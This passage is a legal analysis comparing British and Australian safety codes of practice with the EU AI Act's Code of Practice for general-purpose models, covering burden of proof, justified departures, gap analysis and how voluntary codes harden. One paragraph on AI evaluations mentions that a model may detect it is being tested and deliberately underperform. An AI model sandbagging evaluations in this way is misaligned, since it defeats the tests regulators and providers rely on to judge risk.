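The Commission can ask a provider to take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. The provision allowing this does not mention Article 55. To require safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". It therefore has no obvious power to order a provider to run a test that Article 55 requires, though it could run the test itself or fine the provider for not running it. The Commission can restrict or recall a model without first evaluating it or finding such a concern, as long as the step is necessary and appropriate.

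The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, lets the Commission request access to a model's source code and weights (the numbers the model learns in training) when it evaluates the model. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot see what the evaluators are testing. A provider that refuses access risks a fine for the refusal alone.

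The same regulation sets out the procedure for fines. The provider has at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. The provider can see the documents on which the findings rely, but it may get only edited versions of some, which its outside lawyers and experts can read in full. The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, but the total cannot normally exceed ten years.

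### Why breaking a measure is not an infringement

The AI Act has no express rule like the one at the start of section 17, but it has the same effect because its grounds for a fine do not include failing to follow a code. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 101, a provider that has cooperated with the Commission's use of its other powers can be fined only for infringing "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", and the Code is not part of the regulation. Recital 169, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, likewise describes fines as a way to enforce obligations "imposed under this Regulation".

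A signatory therefore does not commit an infringement merely by missing the Code's deadline for updating its Framework. The Commission would have to connect the delay to one of the four duties in Article 55, for instance by showing that the company had stopped assessing a new risk. This would be easy if the Framework was two years out of date and the model had changed completely, but very hard if the update was a week late. However, giving the Commission a false date for the update could itself lead to a fine.

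Undertakings in the Code also differ from the commitments that a provider offers to settle an investigation. The Commission can make those commitments binding and, under its procedural regulation, can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks them.

### Two readings of "demonstrate"

If a provider of a systemic-risk model follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard, *Article 55* requires it to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". A signatory that skips a measure must probably do the same for the duty that the measure covers.

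"Demonstrate" could mean only that the provider has to tell the Commission what it does instead and why that is enough. It could also put the burden of proof on the provider, so that the Commission could find a breach of Article 55 whenever the provider failed to convince it.

The choice between these readings matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a provider protects its model from theft with its own method, describes it fully, and experts disagree about whether it would stop a capable thief. On the first reading, the provider has done what the sentence requires, and the Commission cannot fine it for poor security without proving that the method was inadequate. On the second, the experts' disagreement counts against the provider, which is how section 17 would treat a British employer.

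There is a respectable case for shifting the burden. A company does not normally demonstrate that something is adequate just by describing it. The provider also knows far more about its model than the Commission does, one of the reasons for the reverse burden in *Davies*. The GDPR has similar wording, requiring organisations to "be able to demonstrate" that they comply. In a 2023 case about hackers who had stolen data from the Bulgarian tax authority, the EU's Court of Justice held, based on those words, that the organisation must prove that its security was appropriate.

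But that case concerned a claim for compensation, where the presumption of innocence does not apply. The EU courts apply that presumption to fines under competition law, so the Commission has to prove the infringement. The EU legislature would need clear words to depart from this, and Article 55(2) has nothing as clear as section 40's "it shall be for the accused to prove". The AI Act contains express presumptions elsewhere, such as the one based on computing power, so its drafters could have written one into Article 55(2).

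Other parts of the Act and its procedural rules also support the first reading. Article 101 allows a fine only when the European Commission "finds" an intentional or negligent infringement, and the Commission's procedural regulation refers to the information it needs "to prove an infringement". Under Recital 117, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, providers should "be able to demonstrate compliance using alternative adequate means". This seems to leave providers free to choose another method, and nothing in it suggests that they lose the benefit of the doubt by doing so.

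The European Commission's practice also fits the first reading. Its FAQ asks non-signatories to "report" and "explain" their measures, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. The Commission would need fewer such requests if it could treat an unconvincing explanation as proof of a breach. The FAQ does not bind the courts, and the Commission could still argue for the second reading in a difficult case, probably citing the Bulgarian judgment. On the present text, though, the provider should win that argument when a fine is at stake.

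Even if the sentence only creates a duty to supply information, a provider that gives no account of its alternative breaches Article 55(2) itself, and the Commission could presumably fine it for that without proving that its safety measures were poor. Silence or an evasive answer also makes the Commission's case much easier to prove, though the burden of proof stays with the Commission throughout. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about a cement cartel, the Court of Justice accepted that one side's evidence may be strong enough to require an explanation from the other, and that if none is given, the court may conclude that the first side has proved its case.

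### A skipped test in both systems

Suppose that a code approved for section 2 advises warehouses to test every forklift truck's brakes weekly. A company skips the tests for three months to save time, and no accident happens. Suppose also that an AI provider has signed the Code, under which signatories must always analyse four risks, including large-scale cyberattacks. The provider releases a systemic-risk model without testing whether it could help with such attacks, and none follows.

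At the warehouse company's trial, the prosecution proves that staff worked near the trucks and that the company skipped the tests. If the court considers the advice on brakes relevant to whether staff were at risk, section 17 requires the court to treat that risk as proved unless the company shows that it dealt with the risk in another way. The company says that sensors measured every truck's braking each time it stopped and locked any truck that braked badly. It has to prove that, more likely than not, this kept staff as safe as the duty required. If the sensor records are patchy and the jury cannot decide, the company loses this argument. The company could still try section 40, but it would have little chance because a weekly brake test is so cheap.

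In the provider's case, the Commission asks for the Model Report and the test records, which show that the provider never ran the test. The Commission must then prove a breach of Article 55. The provider replies that the model is a slightly smaller version of one it had tested thoroughly a month earlier, so those results still applied. If the experts are evenly divided on whether that was good enough, the Commission cannot fine the provider for breaching Article 55.

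| Question | British prosecution | Commission fine |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company skip the test? | The prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt | The Commission must prove it, but can demand the records |
| Did that break the duty? | The court takes the risk to staff as proved | The Commission must prove that the provider's testing fell short of Article 55 |
| Was another method good enough? | The company must prove it on the balance of probabilities | The provider must explain its method, and the Commission must prove it inadequate |
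| Could the company reasonably have done more? | The company must prove that it could not | Article 55 does not ask this |
| Was the company at fault? | The prosecution need not prove intention or negligence | The Commission must prove one or the other |
| Who loses if the evidence on the other method is evenly balanced? | The company | The Commission |

Lack of harm is no defence in either case. Section 2 covers exposure to risk, and Article 55 requires the evaluation itself. A provider with no earlier results to rely on would therefore be in serious difficulty even if its model proved harmless. If it had knowingly skipped the evaluation, the Commission would have little trouble proving intention. The absence of harm would matter more to the penalty, since the Commission must consider the gravity of the infringement.

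Neither regulator has to go through all this to deal with the danger. An HSE inspector who believes that the warehouse company is breaking the law can order it to start testing its brakes. When there has been no accident, the company is much more likely to receive such an order than a summons.

The Commission can itself test the provider's model for cyberattack risk and require safeguards if the results give rise to serious and substantiated concern. In urgent cases, its procedural regulation also lets it keep a model off the market on a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning one that appears justified at first sight. Article 94 of the EU AI Act gives providers the procedural rights that companies have under EU product-safety law, including reasons for a decision and normally a hearing beforehand. But a provider that would successfully contest a fine could still lose months of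 sales while the Commission investigates.

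## Departing from a code and justifying the alternative

An employer or an AI provider that departs from a safety code may have to show that its alternative works, whereas a listed company that departs from a corporate governance code only has to give its reasons. Lawyers often describe codes that allow departures as "comply or explain", but the phrase comes from British company law and fits neither safety system well.

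### The origin of comply or explain

In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under Sir Adrian Cadbury to examine the financial side of how companies are run. Confidence in company accounts was low, and the scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's business empire lowered it further. The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) contained a Code of Best Practice for listed companies.

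Companies did not have to follow this governance code, but the Stock Exchange planned to require every listed company registered in the UK to state whether it complied and "give reasons for any areas of non-compliance". A company had to deal with each departure individually, and its auditors would review the parts of the statement they could verify objectively. The exchange could publicly censure a company that omitted the statement.

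The governance code recommended, for example, an audit committee of at least three non-executive directors. A small company could appoint two and explain in its annual report that a third would cost more than it was worth. It did not have to prove that two directors could supervise the auditors as well as three. Shareholders who disliked the explanation could question the board, vote against its members or sell their shares.

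The Cadbury Committee expected this to work better than legislation, which would set a minimum standard and encourage boards to follow its letter rather than its spirit. In a paper for a committee meeting in December 1994, Cadbury reported that all but one of 631 companies had published the statement. *A Review of Compliance with Cadbury* found very high adherence to the governance code itself, which Cadbury partly credited to the Stock Exchange's rule. Neither finding shows that companies gave good explanations when they departed from the code.

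The Combined Code replaced Cadbury's in 1998, according to Lexis Web's *Codes of Practice*, and the UK Corporate Governance Code later replaced it. A company that departs from the modern version should give a fuller explanation, including the background, a clear rationale and the effect of the departure. Shareholders still judge the explanation.

### Departing from a British approved code

An employer can depart from an approved code without notifying HSE, publishing a statement or asking permission. It has to justify the departure only if an inspector challenges it or HSE prosecutes, and in court it bears the burden of showing that it complied with the law in another way.

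The law firm Howes Percival advises that the employer's measures must be "every bit as effective" as those in the approved code, and warns that this is hard to prove. The advice is sensible but slightly stricter than the law. Section 17 of the 1974 Act requires the court to be satisfied that the employer met the legal requirement, and HSE's wording is similar. If an approved code recommended more than the duty required, an employer could do slightly less than the code recommends and still comply, though few employers would want to argue this before a jury that has read the code.

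HSE's inspectors also look mainly at the risk that remains. They use the Enforcement Management Model, a framework for deciding what action to take, to compare the risk they find with the risk that would remain if the employer complied with the law. HSE calls the difference the "risk gap". An employer whose alternative leaves no such gap is unlikely to face enforcement action, even if its measures are very different from those in the approved code.

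Suppose an approved code recommends barriers between forklift trucks and people on foot, but a warehouse's aisles are too narrow to fit barriers. The company instead runs the trucks only at night, when nobody is picking orders, and installs a gate that cuts the power to every truck if someone opens it. This serves the same purpose as the barriers and may well be safer, provided that nobody props the gate open or disables the switch.

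A prudent company would record its reasoning before it started working this way. Employers with five or more employees must already write down the significant findings of their risk assessments, so the natural place is in the assessment itself. The record should include:

- the provision that the company is not following, and the danger it addresses;
- why the recommended method does not suit the site;
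- the alternative, with test results or other evidence that it controls the danger;
- who made the judgement, what they knew about the subject and what the staff thought;
- how often someone will check the gate, and what would make the company reconsider.

The checks matter as much as the original decision, because a good assessment from January will not help much if the gate was logged as broken from March to June.

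### Flexibility inside the EU Code

A signatory to the EU Code can sometimes take a different approach and still adhere to it. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, describes the Code as very "outcome focused", which leaves some room for innovation. Only some measures fit this description, so a provider has to check the wording of each.

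The clearest case is Appendix 4 of the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald and colleagues, which pairs each security objective with a recommended method. One objective is to prevent unauthorised access to a model's parameters while they are stored or in transit, and the method includes keeping the encryption keys on a chip called a Trusted Platform Module. Under Measure 6.2, a signatory may deviate from the listed method, for instance because of its digital infrastructure, if its alternative achieves the same objective. It could therefore keep its keys in a separate secure hardware device. The signatory must justify the choice in its Model Report, so the AI Office learns of the deviation without having to ask.

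Many other measures require only something "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a justification for any such choice they rely on and to show it to the AI Office on request. Measure 8.1 describes a structure for allocating responsibility within the company. A signatory that adopts this structure is presumed to have fulfilled the measure, but it may choose another.

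Two of the Code's recitals also support flexibility, though they do not create exemptions:

- **Proportionality.** Under recital (c), the principle that scrutiny should match the risk also covers "the level of detail in documentation and reporting", and providers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. This could justify a shorter report on a low risk, but hardly the omission of a test that a measure expressly requires.
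- **Alternative means.** Recital (f) covers providers that can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" with greater efficiency. Signatories accept that such innovations advance the state of the art and merit consideration for wider adoption. They do not agree that a provider using one has adhered to the measure it replaced.

Recital (f), read literally, would not cover even a safer method if it were less efficient. The AI Office is unlikely to insist on that reading, because recital (i) calls for interpretation in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

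#### Models that are similarly safe or safer

The Code also requires less work for a model that is no more dangerous than one the provider already understands. This "safe reference model" must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a Model Report sent to the AI Office. The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

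It then compares the new model with the reference model, one systemic risk at a time. The new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for a risk if:

1. the provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about;
2. the new model scores no higher on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk;
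3. no known difference between the models, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in the risk.

The provider must allow a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information. If a new model is weaker than its predecessor at biology but much better at hacking, it could qualify for biological risk but not for cyberattacks. The provider does not need outside evaluators for a risk for which the model qualifies. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the regular six-monthly update of the Model Report.

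A model can lose this status without changing. If researchers discover that its reference model is dangerous, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Accepting older models as reference models without a full assessment is also a weakness, because the exemption may then depend mainly on nobody having found a problem yet.

### Going beyond the Code's flexibility

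If none of these provisions applies, a signatory that skips a measure has departed from the Code. The Commission lets providers opt out of whole chapters, but the Code has no procedure for opting out of a single measure and explaining why. The closest provision is Measure 1.3, which requires a signatory to review any failures to follow its own Framework, give the reasons and plan remedies where future failures are likely. That review covers the signatory's own commitments, which may differ from the Code's measures.

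A signatory that has omitted a test would be wise to tell the AI Office before the model's release, ideally in the Model Report. It can then correct the omission by an agreed date or defend its own method as an alternative adequate means of complying with the relevant duty. If it says nothing, it may have to defend an inaccurate report as well as the missing test.

### What a non-signatory reports

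A provider that has not signed the Code has to explain itself earlier than a British employer does. The European Commission has providers submit documents through EU SEND, a secure platform. These include reports on how non-signatories "intend to comply" with the Act. A non-signatory could use such a report to present the gap analysis that the Commission suggests.

The Commission takes the same approach to the separate code on labelling AI-generated content. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) points out that non-signatories to that code must independently explain and document their measures and may have to compare them with the code. The paper concludes that the alternatives are "not equivalent in practical terms" to signing.

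The EU system resembles comply or explain more closely than the British system does, because the provider gives its reasons without waiting for a prosecution. But the provider usually gives them in confidence, to a regulator that can fine it, and they have to show that it meets the duty.

| Who departs | Who hears the reasons | When | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A listed company, from the governance code | Shareholders | In each annual report | Why it departed |
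| An employer, from an approved code | Nobody, unless HSE or a court asks | Usually after a challenge | That it met the legal duty another way |
| A signatory, within the Code's flexibility | The AI Office | In the Model Report or on request | That it meets the conditions for that flexibility |
| A signatory, beyond that flexibility | The AI Office | The Code has no procedure | That its alternative is adequate under Article 55 |
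| A non-signatory | The AI Office | In advance | That its own measures are adequate under the Act |

### A gap analysis worked through

In its FAQ, the Commission suggests only a comparison of measures. A useful gap analysis would also identify the purpose of each of the Code's measures, because a provider cannot show that a substitute works without knowing what it is supposed to achieve. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models, has published an example safety framework that matches each clause to the Code measure it comes from. A provider could use it as a checklist.

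In this invented example, Larkfield, a provider that has not signed the Code, is about to release a model that is better at cyberattacks than any of its earlier ones. Larkfield wants to use an internal team instead of independent external evaluators.

| Part of the analysis | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Appendix 3.5: qualified independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to the provider's own tests |
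| Purpose | To find dangers that the first team missed, and to get a judgement from people with no stake in the release |
| Substitute | A second internal team of twelve, which reports to the board, has 30 business days and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and sends its findings to the AI Office unedited |
| Evidence of equal effect | In a trial on an older model, the second team found 34 of 40 planted problems and an outside firm found 31 |
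| Remaining gap | The team depends on Larkfield for its pay, and it found few of the problems that the first team had missed |
| Likely question from the AI Office | Why not hire the outside firm, at least for the cyberattack tests? |

Some of Larkfield's justification is strong. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, so 30 is generous, and the second team has the kind of access evaluators should have under the Code. Larkfield has also noticed that the Code requires external tests "in addition to" internal ones. Offering only its ordinary testing team's results would have removed the second check.

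The trial's totals also favour Larkfield's second team, which found 34 of the 40 problems to the outside firm's 31, but the outside firm was much more useful as a second check. Larkfield's first team had found 30 problems, and the second team found the same 30 and four more. The outside firm missed seven of those 30 but found eight of the ten that the first team had missed, so together they would have found 38. The outside firm probably added more because Larkfield's two teams share the same tools and habits.

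Ten missed problems are too few to prove much, and a trial with planted problems cannot test independence. Everyone in the trial knew that finding a problem counted as success, whereas finding one before a real release could cost the company months of revenue. Larkfield could strengthen its case with examples of the second team delaying earlier releases, or with a rule that the team's members hold no shares. But no employee can meet the Code's definition of independent evaluators, which requires that they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider.

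The scarcity of outside evaluators would be a weak argument for Larkfield, because it never looked for any. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, does say that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. But the Code already lets a signatory go without external evaluators if it started looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. The signatory must then take account of the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

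Larkfield's best argument is that Article 55, which it is legally required to follow, requires adversarial testing but does not mention outside evaluators. Recital 114 of the AI Act refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. Larkfield could therefore admit that its substitute is weaker than the Code's measure but still argue that it is adequate. That argument would be reasonable for a model with modest new abilities. If the model is unusually good at cyberattacks, Larkfield would do better to hire the outside firm for the cyberattack tests and keep its second team for the rest.

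### How justifications fail

Most bad justifications have one of these faults:

- **They argue from cost alone.** A cheaper method is not as safe merely because it is cheaper. Cost belongs to a British employer's separate defence under section 40, which Article 55 lacks, and recital (f) of the Code values efficiency only when the safety outcome is at least as good.
- **They match the wording but miss the purpose.** A provider hires an outside firm, gives it three days with the public version of the model and reports that an external evaluation took place. The firm was external, but it had no realistic chance of finding anything new. The Cadbury Committee warned companies about this in 1992, when it told them to put "substance over form".
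- **They were written afterwards.** An explanation dated a week after an accident looks like a defence prepared by lawyers. It can still succeed, because the court or the Commission has to decide what the company did rather than when it wrote it down, but the company will need better evidence to support it.
- **They describe an earlier version.** A provider tests its model in March and gives it access to new tools in July. The March results may no longer show what the model can do, and the warehouse would have the same problem if it bought faster trucks.

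### Machine guards and AI evaluations

It is much easier to show equivalence for a machine guard than for an AI evaluation. Suppose an approved code recommends a fixed guard on a press, but the operator has to reach in to load each part. The company installs a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the press when a hand breaks one of them. The curtain must be far enough away for the press to stop before the hand arrives. The usual formula, from the international standard ISO 13855, is:

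*minimum distance = speed of approach × total stopping time + an allowance for how far a hand can get through before the beams detect it*

If a hand moves at 2,000 millimetres a second and the press stops in 0.15 seconds, the first part is 300 millimetres. The allowance can be zero if the beams are closely spaced. An engineer can measure the stopping time repeatedly, and a second engineer with the same equipment should get nearly the same answer. If the curtain is 350 millimetres away, the company has good evidence that the press will stop in time.

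AI evaluations have no comparable formula. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the lack of technical standards for testing the most advanced models can lead assessors to design and analyse their studies inconsistently. Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do, or the model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. The Code requires providers to guard against both problems, but nobody can be sure they have succeeded. Even if two evaluations find nothing dangerous, both may have missed the same thing.

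Suppose each of two tests misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time. If their weaknesses are unrelated, both will miss it only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If their weaknesses are identical, both will miss it 30% of the time and the second test adds nothing. A second test is therefore more useful when it shares fewer weaknesses with the first, which is why Larkfield's second team added so little. For a real model, the miss rate is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the abilities the tests should find.

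This uncertainty also affects the Code's own methods. A non-signatory can fairly reply that the AI Office does not know how reliable external evaluations are either, so it should not treat them as a proven standard. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it supports adding different kinds of tests more than removing one. In practice, the two sides will probably have to compare the conditions for good testing, such as expertise, time, access and independence, because they cannot compare results with much confidence. Security alternatives are somewhat easier to judge, since a provider can pay skilled attackers to try to break both systems.

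A provider can also respond to uncertainty by assuming the worse result. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public account of how it manages severe risks, reports that the company has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. A provider that does this doesn't have to prove that a test was accurate, but it may apply safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.

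### How companies have mapped their practices to the Code

OpenAI (2026) published that framework on 28 May. It is both the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code and the document that California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's power to fine began, the company described its approach more generally in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026). That statement covers testing, security, incident response and outside experts, but does not go through the Code measure by measure.

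The May framework is detailed enough to compare with the Code, and the two differ most on harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. The Code requires measurable risk tiers for all four and allows alternative criteria only for risks outside them. OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its work on manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may address many of these risks better than testing beforehand.

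That is an explanation in the Cadbury sense, since readers can see where the company differs and why, but it is incomplete as a claim of equivalence. Monitoring could well catch an organised influence campaign that a laboratory test would never reproduce, but only after the campaign has begun, and the framework contains no evidence that the two approaches protect people equally well. The unredacted version sent to the AI Office may include more.

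A smaller difference is that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside evaluators, whereas signatories to the Code "will ensure" that such evaluators test the model unless an exception applies. This does not show that OpenAI has skipped any external tests, and the same document lists third-party evaluations among the evidence OpenAI considers. If the company finds that it has not adhered to the Code, it promises to draft and carry out a remediation plan. It therefore treats such departures as faults to correct, which leaves less room to defend a permanent alternative.

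Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the Californian law "and other regulatory requirements". The framework covers the same four kinds of risk as the EU Code. The company's transparency page also lists outside bodies that have tested its models, including METR and the British and American government institutes. It shows which of the company's practices correspond to which voluntary commitments, such as the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, but is too general to show whether any particular practice would satisfy a measure of the EU Code.

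Outsiders have made more systematic comparisons. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* matched passages from companies' documents to the measures in what appears to be the Code's third draft. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures, but it was not intended to indicate legal compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) used the Code's appendices on evaluation as a reference for reviewing eight developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which had not signed the Code. Both comparisons could help a provider draft the first columns of a gap analysis. The evidence that a substitute works has to come from the provider's own tests and records, which companies seldom publish in full.

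## Judging whether a voluntary code has become a rule in practice

A code can remain voluntary in law long after companies have stopped feeling free to depart from it. Lawyers call the shift towards a binding rule "hardening". A legislature can harden a code openly by making it binding, or the code can harden gradually as regulators, courts and customers stop accepting anything else. British approved codes have hardened only in part over fifty years, whereas two Australian states have made it a legal duty to follow such codes or match their standard. The Commission already uses the EU Code as its yardstick, but there is no legal penalty for departing from it.

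### Four signs of hardening

A lawyer can judge how far a code has hardened by looking for four signs:

| Sign | Evidence that counts | Evidence that is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for departure | A law punishes companies that neither follow the code nor match its standard | A court treats a departure as evidence that the company broke some other duty |
| The regulator's yardstick | Officials compare every company with the code, including those that use another method | Officials check signatories against the text they signed |
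| Disappearing alternatives | Companies give up other methods that work, or the regulator rejects them | Nearly everyone follows the code because it is the cheapest good method |
| Adoption by others | Courts, customers, insurers or later laws require the code itself | Law firms recommend following it |

Penalties for departing from a code are enough to make it a rule in law. The other signs concern practice and vary in degree, so a code may show one of them strongly and still leave companies a real choice.

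The disappearance of alternatives to a code's methods is the most revealing sign that the code has become a rule, but it is also the hardest to observe. If every warehouse tests its truck brakes weekly, as an approved code advises, the managers may fear prosecution, or they may simply find a weekly test cheap and sensible. The best way to tell is to find a company that openly used another method and see how the regulator responded. If the regulator was satisfied, companies still have a choice.

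### British approved codes after fifty years

Ignoring an approved code is not an offence in Britain, but section 17 makes an offence easier to prove against an employer who ignored one. HSE's Enforcement Management Model groups approved codes with Acts and regulations as "defined" standards, which carry more authority than ordinary guidance. An inspector therefore first judges the employer against the code, though the employer can still show that its own method controls the risk.

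Many employers have mistakenly believed that guidance was compulsory, as the Health and Safety Commission documented in its *Review of Health and Safety Regulation*, published in May 1994. The review still found broad support for the structure that the Robens Committee had proposed, and concern that changing it would be disruptive.

Such a misunderstanding can turn a voluntary text into a rule in practice without anyone deciding that it should be one. A manager who thinks guidance is compulsory won't look for another method, and a consultant who thinks the same won't suggest one to other firms. Ordinary guidance may therefore have narrowed employers' choices almost as much as approved codes have, even though it has no special status in court.

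Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, published the next major review, *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, in 2011. It concentrated on about 200 regulations and the 53 approved codes that HSE then owned. Löfstedt considered the regulations broadly sound and attributed much of the burden on business to the way people interpreted and applied them. Some of the pressure on firms came from third parties that encouraged them to do more than the law required. He recommended that HSE review all its approved codes.

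HSE consulted on the future of 30 of them between July and September 2012. Health and Safety Bulletin, a trade journal, described the results a year later:

- **Revision.** HSE set out to make the code on hazardous substances easier to understand. Of the 151 respondents who expressed a view, 135 supported revising it.
- **Merger.** HSE proposed combining its two codes on asbestos, with the support of 141 of 161 respondents.
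- **Withdrawal.** HSE decided to drop the code on children in agriculture, which 30 of 48 respondents supported. It argued that the code added little to regulations that were already specific.

HSE also withdrew its approved code on the management of health and safety, a decision that the Bulletin did not attribute wholly to Löfstedt. That code and a core guidance book had been the basis of practical safety management for more than twenty years, and the code's withdrawal caused "widespread consternation". The regulations behind the code stayed in force, so employers' duties did not change. The reaction suggests that many safety managers had treated the code as the rule itself, although some may only have regretted losing useful advice.

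HSE also worried that withdrawing the code on children in agriculture "could send a dangerous (negative) message to the industry", even though the law protecting children on farms would not change.

The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, whose members mainly represent injured claimants, warned the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in its *Consultation on proposed new draft Approved Code of Practice* (2013) that employers may read only the code and assume that following it means full compliance with the regulations. If HSE removed a detail from the code, employers might therefore stop doing something that the regulations still required.

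APIL's main example was cleaning. The existing workplace code advised employers to clean floors at least once a week, but the new draft only advised cleaning "regularly". APIL wanted to keep the weekly minimum because "regularly" could mean daily to one manager and twice a year to another. It cited *Bassie v Merseyside* (2005), in which an employee slipped on dust in a room used for exercise and broke his kneecap.

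The case partly undermines APIL's argument. Cleaners cleaned that room once a week, the minimum in the old code, but there was still a breach of the regulations. An exact figure is easier to follow than a vague word, but it also makes it easier for an employer to stop checking whether it suits the room. An employer who treats a code as the whole of the law can therefore do too little as well as too much.

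It is harder to say whether alternatives have disappeared. Employers do not have to report departures from approved codes, so there is no reliable count of those departures. Civil courts also use the codes to interpret regulations, as in the care-home case *Ellis v Bristol City Council*. The third parties that worried Löfstedt could add to the pressure on a small firm whose insurer or main customer expects it to follow the codes.

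Managers have therefore come to see British codes as more binding, while the codes' legal status has changed less. The basic structure has changed little since the Robens committee reported in 1972, and fifty years later History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* found the committee's main conclusions "profound (and enduring)". HSE could withdraw codes with a minister's consent and a notice, without new regulations, which is evidence that they never became ordinary law.

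### When an inspector orders a firm to follow a code

An inspector can make part of an approved code binding on a particular firm under section 23 of the 1974 Act. Suppose an inspector visits the warehouse and finds forklift trucks and pedestrians sharing an aisle, with no barriers or marked walkways:

1. The inspector must believe that the company is breaking the 1974 Act or its regulations, or has broken them and is likely to do so again. A departure from the approved code is not enough on its own.
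2. The inspector serves an improvement notice, which identifies the legal provision, gives reasons and sets a deadline.
3. The notice may include directions on how to put things right. Section 23 lets the inspector frame these by reference to an approved code, for instance by telling the company to separate trucks and people as the code describes. The inspector may also offer a choice of methods.
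4. The company has 21 days to appeal to an employment tribunal, which can cancel the notice, confirm it or change it. An appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides or the company withdraws.
5. If the notice stands and the company does not comply by the deadline, it commits an offence, with the same maximum penalties as a breach of section 2.

After the notice, the company can no longer defend itself simply by arguing that the code is voluntary, because it would be breaking an order rather than a code. But the order applies only to that company and the danger the inspector found, so a warehouse across the road can still use another method.

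A company that believes its alternative works can use an appeal to prove it. In *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea* (2018), an inspector had banned the use of corroded stairways on an offshore platform, and later tests showed that the metal was strong enough. The Supreme Court held that the tribunal could consider those tests. The case concerned a prohibition notice, which stops dangerous work, but the same reasoning should also let a warehouse rely on tests of its gates and alarms carried out after it receives an improvement notice.

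The Commission has no equivalent power to order a provider to follow a measure in the EU Code. It can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk, and could presumably describe the safeguard it wants in the Code's words, but the obligation would then come from the AI Act.

### How two Australian states made codes binding

Australia's safety laws descend from the British model of general duties, regulations and codes, but two states now punish businesses that neither follow a code nor match it. Queensland's law changed twice before it reached this point:

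| Law | Role of an approved code | What an alternative has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Queensland's 1995 Act | A business had to follow it or use another method | The same level of protection, with reasonable precautions and proper diligence |
| Queensland's 2011 Act as first passed | A court could use it as evidence | Compliance with the general duty, which an equivalent or higher standard could show |
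| Queensland since July 2018 and New South Wales since July 2026 | A business must follow it or manage the risk differently | A standard of safety equivalent to the code's or higher |

#### Why Queensland restored the duty

Queensland adopted its 2011 Act as part of an effort to give all of Australia the same safety laws. Building unions complained that the Act had weakened the codes, because inspectors could no longer enforce them directly, and had begun pressing the government to move requirements from the codes into regulations. Master Builders Queensland, an industry association, replied that the codes still carried enough legal weight if inspectors and firms used them correctly.

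The state government asked Tim Lyons to review its safety regulator. In *Best Practice Review of Workplace Health and Safety Queensland*, Lyons (2017) sided with the unions on this point. Under the 2011 Act, an inspector could direct a firm to follow a code only after finding a breach of the Act or regulations, much as a British inspector does under section 23. Lyons found this "somewhat more convoluted" than the old system. He wanted one provision making codes the minimum standard, which would give employers, unions and inspectors certainty and remove the need to turn the codes into regulations.

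The new duty is in section 26A of the Queensland Government's *Work Health and Safety Act 2011*. Under the current text, once the minister has approved a code, a person conducting a business or undertaking (a "PCBU", which includes employers) must either "comply with the code" or manage the risks differently to a standard "equivalent to or higher than the standard required under the code". The duty took effect on 1 July 2018, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia NSW WHS Codes of Practice now legally binding on PCBUs* (2025).

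Queensland's Act classes this as a health and safety duty, so breaking it is an offence even if nobody was at risk. The maximum fine for a company is 5,000 penalty units, whose dollar value the state adjusts. This triples if the breach exposed someone to a risk of death or serious injury. The first sign that a code is becoming a rule is therefore clear in Queensland but not in Britain.

#### Stricter than Britain on the standard, perhaps gentler on proof

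Section 26A requires a Queensland employer who uses an alternative to an approved code to match the code's standard, even where the code recommends more than the general duty would require. In Britain the alternative only has to meet the legal duty, which may be slightly less than the code recommends.

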